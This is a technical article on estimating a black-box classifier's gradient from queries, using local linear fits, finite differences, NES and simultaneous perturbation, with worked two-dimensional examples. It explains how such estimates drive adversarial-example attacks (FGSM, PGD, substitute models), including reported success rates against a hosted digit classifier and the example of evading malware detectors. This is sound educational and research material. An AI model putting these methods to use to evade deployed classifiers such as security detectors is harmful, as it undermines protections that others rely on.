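# Estimating a black-box classifier's gradient at one input with a local linear model

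## What a black-box classifier reveals, and why its gradient matters

A black-box classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes and whose parameters are hidden from its users. To query it, a user sends an input, such as a photograph, and receives an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. The classifier's gradient at an input is the rate at which the output changes as each number in the input changes. A user can estimate the gradient by querying a few inputs that lie close together, fitting a linear model to the outputs, and taking that model's slope.

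Researchers study this estimate mostly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed by a small, bounded amount so that the classifier gets them wrong. The standard attacks follow the gradient to find these inputs, and computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters. An attacker with a good enough estimate can run the same attacks without the parameters.

### From logits to loss and margin

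In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe a classifier as a function that takes a list of $d$ numbers and returns one number per class. A greyscale image has one intensity between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a colour image has three, so a 28-by-28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has $d = 784$.

For each class $i$ a neural network first computes a number $z_i(x)$, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

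$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. A "score" is any number the classifier outputs for a class, whether a logit or a probability. The probabilities determine the differences between logits, because $\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$, but not the logits themselves, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

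An attacker can use two summaries of the scores, the loss and the margin. The loss measures how badly the output fits a given label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, which is zero when the model gives the label probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on fixed data, while an attack leaves the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. It shrinks to zero at the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes.

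### The gradient and what it gives an attacker

The gradient of a score or loss $f$ at an input $x$ is the vector of its $d$ partial derivatives, $\nabla f(x) = (\partial f/\partial x_1, \dots, \partial f/\partial x_d)$. Its use comes from the first-order Taylor formula, which approximates a smooth function near $x$ by a linear one:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the input. Given the gradient, the formula predicts the effect of any small change, including ones nobody has tried.

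Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Suppose the attacker may move each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$ and wants the loss to rise as much as possible. Under the linear approximation the rise is the sum of the terms $\delta_i \, \partial L/\partial x_i$, and each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its partial derivative. The best move is therefore

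$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

and the predicted rise is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. That sum has $d$ terms. If their average size is $m$, the loss rises by about $\varepsilon m d$, which can be large for an image with many pixels even when no single pixel changes visibly. In one demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the label, a step about as large as the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

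For logistic regression, a linear model followed by a squashing function, the FGSM step is exactly the most damaging change of its size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same $\varepsilon$, a deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Neither model had any defences, and a quarter of the full intensity range is a large change to a pixel, though people can still read the digits.

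A deep network is not linear, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point within it. When the limit is $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, projection clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. FGSM is the case of one step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, which led the researchers to conjecture that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much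 better. Their evidence is experimental, and they allow that isolated points of much higher loss may exist, but the conjecture explains why so much work on black-box models aims to recover the gradient and then use it in PGD.

Which function the attacker differentiates also matters. For the cross-entropy loss the gradient works out as

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, (\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y)$$

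so every term carries the probability of a rival class. If the model is so confident that the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1 and the rest as 0, the gradient vanishes and the attack has no direction to follow. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) describes this failure and the usual remedy, which is to work from the logits, as Carlini and Wagner did with an objective built on the logit margin. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) gives a further reason for the same choice: logits vary mostly linearly with the input, while the loss can vary exponentially. Anyone fitting a linear model to the outputs should care about that as well.

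Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks made of linear pieces. It found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different pieces, with more boundaries between pieces along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which counts against the explanation. The attack still works, but the result suggests that a linear description of a network is most reliable very close to the input, and perhaps least reliable in the direction an attacker most wants to go.

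### Three levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the network's parameters and can compute the exact gradient with backpropagation, the routine also used to train the network, in one forward and one backward pass. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) divides black boxes into those that return scores (soft-label) and those that return only the predicted label (hard-label). The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box from black-box attacks in much the same way, and adds a grey-box category for attackers who know, for example, the architecture but not the parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use the same interface as ordinary users.

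A classifier's scores are enough to estimate its gradient. The probability of class $y$ gives the loss for $y$, and the two largest probabilities give the margin. Both change slightly when the input does. Labels provide much less information. Almost everywhere, two neighbouring inputs have the same label, so the difference between the outputs is zero and gives no information about the slope. Labels change only near the decision boundary, so methods for label-only models have to start there.

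Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, doubt that such attacks are a serious threat, because someone who sends a doctored image to an online service spoils only their own result. That seems right for a photo-tagging service but not for a classifier that acts as a gatekeeper. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a malware detector, which is useless if the author of a malicious file can make small edits until the detector passes it.

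### A local surrogate and a substitute model

An attacker without the parameters has two broad ways to obtain a gradient. The first is a local linear surrogate, a linear model of the black box around one input:

$$g(\delta) = a + w \cdot \delta$$

The attacker queries points within a small distance $h$ of $x$, called the sampling radius, and chooses $a$ and $w$ so that $g$ fits the returned scores, for instance by least squares. Comparing $g$ with the Taylor formula shows that $a$ estimates $f(x)$ and the slope $w$ estimates $\nabla f(x)$.

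The second way is to train a substitute model, a classifier that imitates the black box over many inputs, and use its gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method when published attacks still assumed knowledge of the model or its training data. The target was a digit classifier, trained and hosted by the company MetaMind, that returned only labels. The researchers drew 100 digits by hand, asked MetaMind for the labels and trained a small network on the result. They then added a copy of each image, altered slightly in the direction that changed the small network's output fastest, asked for labels again, and retrained. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. The researchers then used FGSM on the finished substitute, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, to alter 10,000 test digits, and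 MetaMind's classifier got 78.72% of them wrong. Starting from 150 real test images instead raised the figure to 84.24%.

The substitute built from hand-drawn digits labelled only 67% of ordinary test images correctly. But the method relies on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one network to fool another trained for the same task.

Once trained, a substitute gives gradients at any number of inputs with no further queries, whereas a local linear model needs new queries for each gradient. A linear model in $d$ coordinates has $d + 1$ unknowns, so fitting it takes $d + 1$ queries unless the attacker knows something more about the gradient. For the digits that means 785 queries per gradient, so the 6,400 labels used to train the substitute would be enough for about eight gradients. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that a 200-by-200 colour image would require 120,001 queries, and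 remark that no online service would allow so many in a manageable time. A local surrogate is also useful only close to the input where it was fitted, and PGD moves to a new input at each step. The last estimate is still a fair first guess at the next, because the gradient tends to change little between steps. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps of an attack, where 1 would mean the same direction.

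The local surrogate describes the target itself. Its errors come from curvature, imprecise outputs and too few queries, and the attacker has some control over all of them. A substitute's gradient belongs to a different function, so its usefulness depends on how closely that function resembles the target. Lecture notes by Mądry, Weng and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks II*, list two weaknesses of substitutes. First, examples that transfer are usually assigned to some unrelated class, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong label rarely gets it. Second, training a substitute requires inputs that resemble the target's own training data. The hand-drawn digits show that a small, crude set can be enough, but when Papernot and colleagues used random noise as queries, the substitutes learned nothing useful. Imitating a larger target also takes more resources.

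For some targets, only the substitute makes sense. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the target need not be differentiable and that the substitute method has worked against decision trees. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so a linear model fitted between them has a slope of zero.

An attack does not need the whole gradient, so the query counts for the local method do not rule it out. Ilyas and colleagues ran FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and setting the others by coin toss. The classifier still got more than 60% of the images wrong. About half of the coin tosses were right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct, compared with 50% for pure guessing. This small advantage per coordinate adds up over the 268,203 coordinates of that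 classifier's input.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a classifier with two input numbers and two classes, in which the probability of class 1 is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_1^2), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Softmax reduces to the sigmoid when one class has logit $z$ and the other has logit 0. At the origin, $z = 0$, so $f = 0.5$. The margin is zero, and the origin lies on the decision boundary, the curve $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_1^2 = 0$.

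The sigmoid's own slope is $f(1 - f)$, or 0.25 at the origin. The partial derivatives of $z$ are $3 + 2x_1$ and $-2$, which at the origin are 3 and $-2$. By the chain rule the true gradient is

$$\nabla f(0, 0) = 0.25 \times (3, -2) = (0.75, -0.5)$$

and the ideal local surrogate is $g(\delta) = 0.5 + 0.75\,\delta_1 - 0.5\,\delta_2$.

To make the classifier choose class 2, an attacker lowers $f$ by moving each input coordinate against the sign of its gradient component. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the step leads to $(-0.1, 0.1)$, where the surrogate predicts 0.375 and the classifier returns 0.380. A step ten times as long leads to $(-1, 1)$, where the surrogate predicts $-0.75$, which is not a valid probability, and the classifier returns 0.018.

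## How the linear model is fitted

The ideal surrogate in the worked example came from differentiating the classifier's formula, which an attacker does not have. The attacker has to recover the slope from queries, in five steps:

1. Choose $k$ directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$, each a vector of $d$ numbers.
2. Choose the sampling radius $h$.
3. Query the input $x$ and the $k$ points $x + h u_i$.
4. Subtract the output at $x$ from each of the other outputs and divide by $h$.
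5. Find the slope $w$ that best accounts for the $k$ results.

Step 4 produces the numbers

$$s_i = \frac{f(x + h u_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

where $f$ is any single number computed from the returned scores, such as a probability, a loss or a margin. Each $s_i$ is a finite difference. It estimates the directional derivative of $f$ along $u_i$, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves that way, and for a smooth function the directional derivative equals $u_i \cdot \nabla f(x)$. So every query after the first supplies one linear equation, $u_i \cdot w \approx s_i$, in which the $d$ unknowns are the partial derivatives. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Prior Convictions*, treat black-box gradient estimation in general as this kind of regression problem.

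The equations are only approximate. A smaller $h$ reduces the error from curvature and magnifies the error from imprecise outputs.

### Solving for the slope

Put the directions into a matrix $U$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, and the finite differences into a vector $s$. The weighted least-squares slope is the $w$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \, (s_i - u_i \cdot w)^2$$

where $c_i$ is a positive weight. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the normal equations

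$$U^\top C \, U \, w = U^\top C \, s$$

in which $C$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. These are $d$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. Gradient estimators usually give every point the same weight, while LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, gives more weight to points closer to $x$.

This version forces the surrogate through the output at the centre, so $a = f(x)$. Any error in that output therefore enters every $s_i$. The attacker can instead fit $a$ along with $w$, which makes the centre an ordinary data point and adds one unknown.

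The normal equations have a unique solution only if the directions span all $d$ dimensions. *Error bounds for overdetermined and underdetermined generalized centred simplex gradients* (Hare, Jarry–Bolduc and Planiden, 2020) covers every case with the expression $w = U^{+} s$, where $U^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that are not square or not invertible. The result depends on the number of directions.

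With exactly $d$ independent directions, $U$ is square and invertible, and the slope is $w = U^{-1} s$. The surrogate then interpolates all $d + 1$ outputs, so the weights make no difference. The fit is exact however strongly the classifier curves, so an exact fit is no evidence that the slope is accurate.

With more than $d$ directions, no plane generally passes through all the points, so least squares chooses the plane that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps, or residuals. Large residuals mean that the outputs are noisy or that $f$ is far from linear at this radius. Extra points also average out independent errors. If the errors in the $s_i$ are independent and Gaussian with the same variance, least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator, a standard result that Ilyas and colleagues use in their argument.

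Extra queries are particularly useful for adding the mirror image $x - h u_i$ of every point $x + h u_i$. The second-order term of the Taylor formula is the same on both sides of $x$, so it cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. Hare and colleagues prove that regression on this symmetric set gives the average of the two one-sided fits, and that its curvature error shrinks in proportion to $h^2$ rather than $h$.

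With fewer than $d$ directions, infinitely many slopes fit perfectly. Hare and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(y) = a y_1 + (a+1) y_2 + (4-a) y_3$, queried at the origin, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. The outputs are 0, 4 and 5 for every value of $a$, so they don't determine $a$.

The pseudoinverse then returns the shortest slope that fits, the minimum-norm solution:

$$w = U^\top (U U^\top)^{-1} s$$

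For these three outputs, the minimum-norm slope is $(1, 2, 3)$, which is the true gradient only if $a = 1$. Apart from curvature and output error, the minimum-norm slope is the projection of the gradient onto the space that the directions span. The queries give no information about the gradient's component orthogonal to that space, so the formula sets it to zero. The formula also requires solving only $k$ equations rather than $d$, which helps when $d$ is in the hundreds of thousands.

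### The running example at h = 0.1

The classifier from the worked example, $f(x_1, x_2) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_1^2)$, has the gradient $(0.75, -0.5)$ at the origin. With the two coordinate axes as directions and $h = 0.1$, these are the outputs at the centre and at the four neighbouring points:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.50000 |
| $(0.1, 0)$ | 0.57689 |
| $(0, 0.1)$ | 0.45017 |
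| $(-0.1, 0)$ | 0.42800 |
| $(0, -0.1)$ | 0.54983 |

The first three rows are enough for interpolation. Because the directions are the axes, $U$ is the identity matrix and the slope is just the pair of finite differences:

$$w = \left(\frac{0.57689 - 0.5}{0.1}, \; \frac{0.45017 - 0.5}{0.1}\right) \approx (0.769, -0.498)$$

The first component is too large by 0.019 and the second is off by 0.002. The first error is larger because the term $x_1^2$ makes $f$ curve upwards along the first axis, while $f$ has no curvature along the second axis at the origin.

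Regression on the four outer points gives

$$w = \left(\frac{0.57689 - 0.42800}{0.2}, \; \frac{0.45017 - 0.54983}{0.2}\right) \approx (0.744, -0.498)$$

The error from the upward curve has cancelled, leaving an error of about 0.006 in the opposite direction in the first component, mostly because the sigmoid flattens as it moves away from 0.5. The centre's output also cancels, so the centre doesn't need to be queried, and this fit takes four queries compared with three for interpolation. The gap is wider for an image, at $2d$ queries compared with $d + 1$.

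Fitting the linear model to two points along each coordinate direction gives a standard finite-difference estimate of the gradient. The forward difference uses $x$ and $x + h e_i$, where $e_i$ is the unit vector along the $i$-th coordinate axis, and the central difference uses $x + h e_i$ and $x - h e_i$.

### One formula, different directions

Many published estimators never mention a linear model. They average random directions or search for a better input by trial and error. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, write finite differences, interpolation and the random-direction methods as a single sum:

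$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{f(x + h u_i) - f(x)}{h} \, v_i$$

or, in the central version,

$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{f(x + h u_i) - f(x - h u_i)}{2h} \, v_i$$

The methods differ in the directions $u_i$ and in the vectors $v_i$ that turn the measured slopes back into a gradient. The forward version takes $k + 1$ queries and the central version $2k$. The pseudoinverse adds the regression and minimum-norm fits to the same list:

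| Method | Directions $u_i$ | Vectors $v_i$ | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | coordinate axes | $u_i$ | $d$ |
| Interpolation | any independent set | columns of $U^{-1}$ | $d$ |
| Regression or minimum-norm fit | any set | columns of $U^{+}$ | more or fewer than $d$ |
| Simultaneous perturbation | random entries of $+1$ or $-1$ | $u_i / k$ | any |
| Gaussian directions, including NES | random entries from a standard Gaussian | $u_i / k$ | any |
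| Unit-sphere directions | random vectors of length 1 | $d\,u_i / k$ | any |

To see why such different choices estimate the same thing, suppose that $f$ is exactly linear. Each finite difference then equals $u_i \cdot \nabla f$, and the sum becomes

$$\hat g = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i u_i^\top\right) \nabla f$$

The estimate is exact if the matrix in brackets is the identity, as it always is for finite differences and interpolation. For Gaussian directions it is the identity only on average, because the entries of each direction are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The entries of a random unit vector have an average square of $1/d$, so the unit-vector method multiplies by $d$. Random-direction estimators therefore have an error that the deterministic fits lack, even when the function is linear and the outputs are exact.

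This error can be large in the running example. For the single direction $(1, 1)$ from the simultaneous-perturbation method, with $h = 0.1$, the outputs at $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(-0.1, -0.1)$ are 0.52747 and 0.47752. The central difference is therefore 0.250 and the estimate is $(0.250, 0.250)$, whose second component has the wrong sign. The direction $(1, -1)$ gives a central difference of 1.225 and the estimate $(1.225, -1.225)$, which has the right signs but is far too long. The average of the two estimates is $(0.737, -0.487)$, which is close to the true gradient because the two directions are perpendicular and span the plane, so the bracketed matrix is exactly the identity. If the random draw had produced $(1, 1)$ twice, the second pair of queries would have added no information.

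For the single direction $(1, 1)$, the minimum-norm fit is $(0.125, 0.125)$, half the random-direction estimate. The minimum-norm fit is the projection of the gradient onto that direction. The random-direction estimator multiplies this projection by $d$ so that the average over many draws has the right length. The scaling does not change the direction or signs of the estimate, so it makes no difference to an attack that uses only those.

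The best-known random-direction estimator in attacks on classifiers is called natural evolution strategies (NES). Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, adapted it from a derivative-free optimisation method designed to raise the average score over a random cloud of points rather than the score at one point. For each of $k$ Gaussian directions $u_i$, their procedure adds $f(x + h u_i)\,u_i$ to a running total and subtracts $f(x - h u_i)\,u_i$. After the last direction, it divides the total by $2kh$. The result is the central sum with Gaussian directions, and the paper describes NES as finite differences on a random Gaussian basis.

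In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that when $k$ is much smaller than $d$, the NES estimate and the minimum-norm fit have nearly the same inner product with the true gradient, with high probability. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.002 for the ImageNet classifier with 268,203 coordinates. A modest number of such directions are therefore almost perpendicular to one another, so $U U^\top$ is close to $d$ times the identity, and solving for the minimum-norm fit does little more than rescale the NES sum. An attacker who runs NES with a small query budget is in effect fitting a local linear surrogate.

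The subtraction in step 4 matters most for the random-direction methods. The simpler average of $f(x + h u_i)\,u_i / h$ has the same expected value, because $f(x)$ multiplied by a random direction averages to zero, but it does so slowly. If $f(x) = 0.5$ and $h = 0.001$, each query adds about $500\,u_i$ of noise to the estimate of a gradient whose length may be around 1. Berahas and colleagues point out that the variance of this version grows without limit as $h$ approaches zero, and they discard it. NES avoids this problem by pairing each point with its mirror image, which cancels the $f(x)$ term.

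Gaussian directions also change the meaning of $h$, because a Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. The query points therefore lie about $h\sqrt{d}$ from $x$, or $28h$ for a digit with 784 pixels. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) finds that its error bounds for Gaussian and unit-sphere directions have the same order when the Gaussian $h$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the unit-sphere $h$. Comparing published values of $h$ across the two kinds of direction requires this conversion.

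The same subtraction can also remove a linear function whose slope $m$ is the attacker's existing guess at the gradient, perhaps the estimate from the previous step of an attack. *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) applies the Gaussian estimator to $f$ minus this linear function and adds $m$ back. The random error then depends on the difference between $m$ and the gradient rather than on the whole gradient. In the running example, let $m = (0.7, -0.4)$ and take the unlucky direction $(1, 1)$ again. The slope along it is 0.3 according to $m$ and 0.25 as measured, so the correction is $-0.05$ times $(1, 1)$ and the estimate becomes $(0.65, -0.45)$. Without the guess, the same two queries gave $(0.25, 0.25)$.

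These estimators are much older than adversarial examples. In *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952) showed how to find the maximum of an unknown function from noisy observations by moving the input according to the difference between observations on either side of it. In many dimensions, this means taking a central difference along every axis. The simultaneous-perturbation method instead uses two measurements along one random direction, whatever the dimension.

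Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, reports that under fairly general conditions simultaneous perturbation reaches the same accuracy as finite differences in the same number of steps, with $1/d$ as many measurements. In one application, locating buried objects from electrical readings at the surface, it took about 4 minutes where finite differences would have taken 6 to 7 hours. This result applies to a long search, in which the errors of many poor estimates average out. A single estimate can still be inaccurate, as the direction $(1, 1)$ showed.

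### Nearly parallel directions

If the directions are linearly independent, interpolation has a solution, but the solution may still be inaccurate. When two directions are almost parallel, the queries along them measure almost the same thing, and the rest of the gradient has to be calculated from a small difference between two similar numbers.

Berahas and colleagues put a bound on the damage. Suppose that the directions have length at most 1, that every output is within $\eta$ of its exact value, and that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. By the Taylor formula, each finite difference is then within $Lh/2 + 2\eta/h$ of the true directional derivative. Collecting $d$ such errors into a vector multiplies the bound by at most $\sqrt{d}$, and solving for the slope multiplies it by the norm of the inverse direction matrix:

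$$\|w - \nabla f(x)\| \le \|U^{-1}\| \, \sqrt{d} \left(\frac{Lh}{2} + \frac{2\eta}{h}\right)$$

The norm $\|U^{-1}\|$ is the largest factor by which $U^{-1}$ can stretch a vector. For directions of length 1, its smallest possible value is 1, which it reaches when the directions are perpendicular. For two such directions with cosine similarity $c$, it equals $1/\sqrt{1 - |c|}$, which grows without limit as the directions approach parallel.

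To try this on the running example, keep $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and replace the second axis with $u_2 = (0.96, 0.28)$, about 16 degrees away. The cosine similarity is 0.96, so $\|U^{-1}\| = 5$. The output at $(0.096, 0.028)$ is 0.56001, which gives $s_2 = 0.600$, and the second component of the slope is

$$w_2 = \frac{s_2 - 0.96\,s_1}{0.28} = \frac{0.600 - 0.738}{0.28} \approx -0.493$$

The slope is $(0.769, -0.493)$, almost as accurate as the one found with the axes. This is luck, because the curvature made $s_1$ and $s_2$ too large by similar amounts, 0.019 and 0.020, and the subtraction cancelled most of both errors.

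Reversing the first coordinate of the second direction, to $(-0.96, 0.28)$, undoes the luck. The two directions still lie close to a single line and $\|U^{-1}\|$ is still 5. The output at $(-0.096, 0.028)$ is 0.41708, so $s_2 = -0.829$, where the true directional derivative is $-0.86$. Now the errors add up:

$$w_2 = \frac{s_2 + 0.96\,s_1}{0.28} = \frac{-0.829 + 0.738}{0.28} \approx -0.325$$

The slope is $(0.769, -0.325)$, which is 0.176 from the true gradient, compared with 0.019 for the axes. The errors in the two finite differences, 0.019 and 0.031, form a vector of length 0.036, and solving the equations multiplied that length by 4.9, almost the largest factor possible. Both components of the slope still have the right sign, so an FGSM step would not change, but an error this large would easily flip the sign of a smaller component.

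Imprecise outputs make the estimate worse in a similar way. If the classifier rounds its scores to two decimals, using the axes as directions gives a gradient estimate of $(0.8, -0.5)$. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.96, 0.28)$, which worked well with exact scores, give $(0.8, -0.6)$.

The remedy is to use perpendicular directions, such as the axes or a random rotation of them. Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues (2019), in *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization*, note that these directions give the best bound and reduce the interpolation slope to the sum of the terms $s_i u_i$, a rescaled version of the Gaussian estimator. In high dimensions, checking the angles between pairs of directions is not enough, because a direction can be nearly perpendicular to each of the others and still lie close to the space they span. This becomes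 likely when the number of random directions approaches $d$, so it is then worth making them exactly perpendicular.

Perpendicular directions also save computation. Solving a general system of $d$ equations takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, or about $2 \times 10^{16}$ for the ImageNet classifier. Using perpendicular directions of length 1 reduces this to order $d^2$, and using the coordinate axes reduces it to order $d$. Certain structured random sets, built from matrices whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$ before scaling, need about $d \log d$ operations, though only when $d$ is a power of 2. In *Efficient Calculation of Regular Simplex Gradients*, Coope and Tappenden (2017) achieve order $d$ in both time and storage with directions that are not perpendicular. Their points form a suitably aligned regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle to $d$ dimensions.

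In return, a general set of directions can let the attacker reuse old queries. After a small move to a new input, the attacker could replace only a few points and refit, whereas finite differences would require a full new set. Berahas and colleagues mention this advantage, on the condition that $\|U^{-1}\|$ stays bounded. That condition is likely to be a problem in an attack, because if a PGD step is long compared with $h$, all the old points lie in nearly the same direction from the new input, and the refit has the same error as in the last example.

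## Which slope the fit returns

As the sampling radius shrinks to zero, the slope of a well-spread fit to a smooth function approaches the gradient at $x$. At any radius an attacker can actually use, the fit returns an average of the gradient over the region the query points cover. The central difference is the simplest case. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h} = \frac{1}{2h}\int_{-h}^{h} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + t e_i)\, dt$$

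In the running example, the symmetric fit gave 0.744 for the first component, which is exactly the average of the partial derivative along the first axis between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The derivative at the origin is 0.75, so 0.744 is an error only if the attacker wanted the derivative at that point.

Random query points spread the average over a cloud around $x$ instead of a line segment, which gives the smoothed gradient. How close this is to the gradient at $x$ depends on the model. ReLU networks and decision forests are two common kinds of model that illustrate how much the two gradients can differ.

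### The average over a Gaussian cloud

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, worked out the slope exactly for one way of sampling. They analysed C-LIME, a simplified version of the explanation method LIME. C-LIME draws points $a$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, gives them all the same weight, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. As the number of points grows, the slope converges to

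$$w = \Sigma^{-1} \operatorname{cov}(a, f(a)) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$$

where $\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))$ is the vector of covariances between the output and each coordinate of the input.

The first equality is least squares applied to the whole cloud. The fit chooses $b$ and $w$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(a) - b - w \cdot (a - x)\right)^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)]$, because $a - x$ averages to zero. The intercept is therefore the average score over the cloud, which may differ from the score at $x$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

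$$\Sigma w = \mathbb{E}[(a - x) f(a)] = \operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))$$

These are the normal equations again, with averages over the cloud in place of sums over the sampled points.

The second equality is Stein's lemma, which is an integration by parts. The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $\nabla p(a) = -\Sigma^{-1}(a - x)\,p(a)$, so

$$\Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}[(a - x) f(a)] = -\int f(a)\, \nabla p(a)\, da = \int p(a)\, \nabla f(a)\, da = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$$

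The boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero far from $x$.

The average on the right is also the definition of SmoothGrad, an explanation method for models whose gradients are available. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input because a network's gradient can fluctuate sharply over very short distances. Fitting a plane to Gaussian samples therefore gives, in expectation, the same vector as averaging exact gradients, but requires only queries to the model instead of access to its parameters.

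When $\Sigma = h^2 I$, the covariance formula becomes $\mathbb{E}[f(x + hu)\,u]/h$, where $u$ is a standard Gaussian direction. Least squares and NES both estimate this slope, so they differ only in their random error.

In the running example, a cloud with $h = 0.1$ has a smoothed gradient of about $(0.727, -0.485)$, compared with the true gradient of $(0.75, -0.5)$ at the origin. With $h = 1$ it is about $(0.26, -0.21)$. Most of that larger cloud lies where the sigmoid has flattened, so the smoothed gradient is only a little more than a third as long as the true one. Its direction has hardly changed, with a cosine similarity still above 0.99. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient would be unaffected, but a prediction of how far the score will move would be badly wrong. The function in this example varies gently, though, and the direction may change more for a network with many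 kinks.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the equivalence on small networks with 2, 11 and 15 input features. The C-LIME and SmoothGrad explanations moved closer together as the number of samples grew, and were close by about 100 samples. Their theoretical bound requires far more samples. It also rises as the cloud becomes very small, whereas smaller clouds converged faster in the experiments. The researchers suspect that the mismatch comes from their worst-case style of proof, which seems right. With exact outputs, least squares recovers a linear function perfectly from any $d + 1$ independent points, so the random error comes only from the function's curvature within the cloud, which has little effect when the cloud is small.

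They also proved that the smoothed gradient changes gradually as the input moves. The bound on its rate of change is proportional to the largest gradient of $f$ divided by $h$, and does not depend on the number of coordinates. A wide cloud (large $h$) therefore gives an estimate that stays useful over a longer stretch of an attack but describes the starting point less precisely.

### LIME as distributed measures something else

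Explaining a prediction by its local gradient is an older idea than LIME. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed it for arbitrary classifiers in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2010). Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe such methods as computing the partial derivatives of the model at the example being explained. LIME fits a linear model to nearby predictions. In the C-LIME variant, this fit estimates the same derivatives, but in the standard software it estimates something different.

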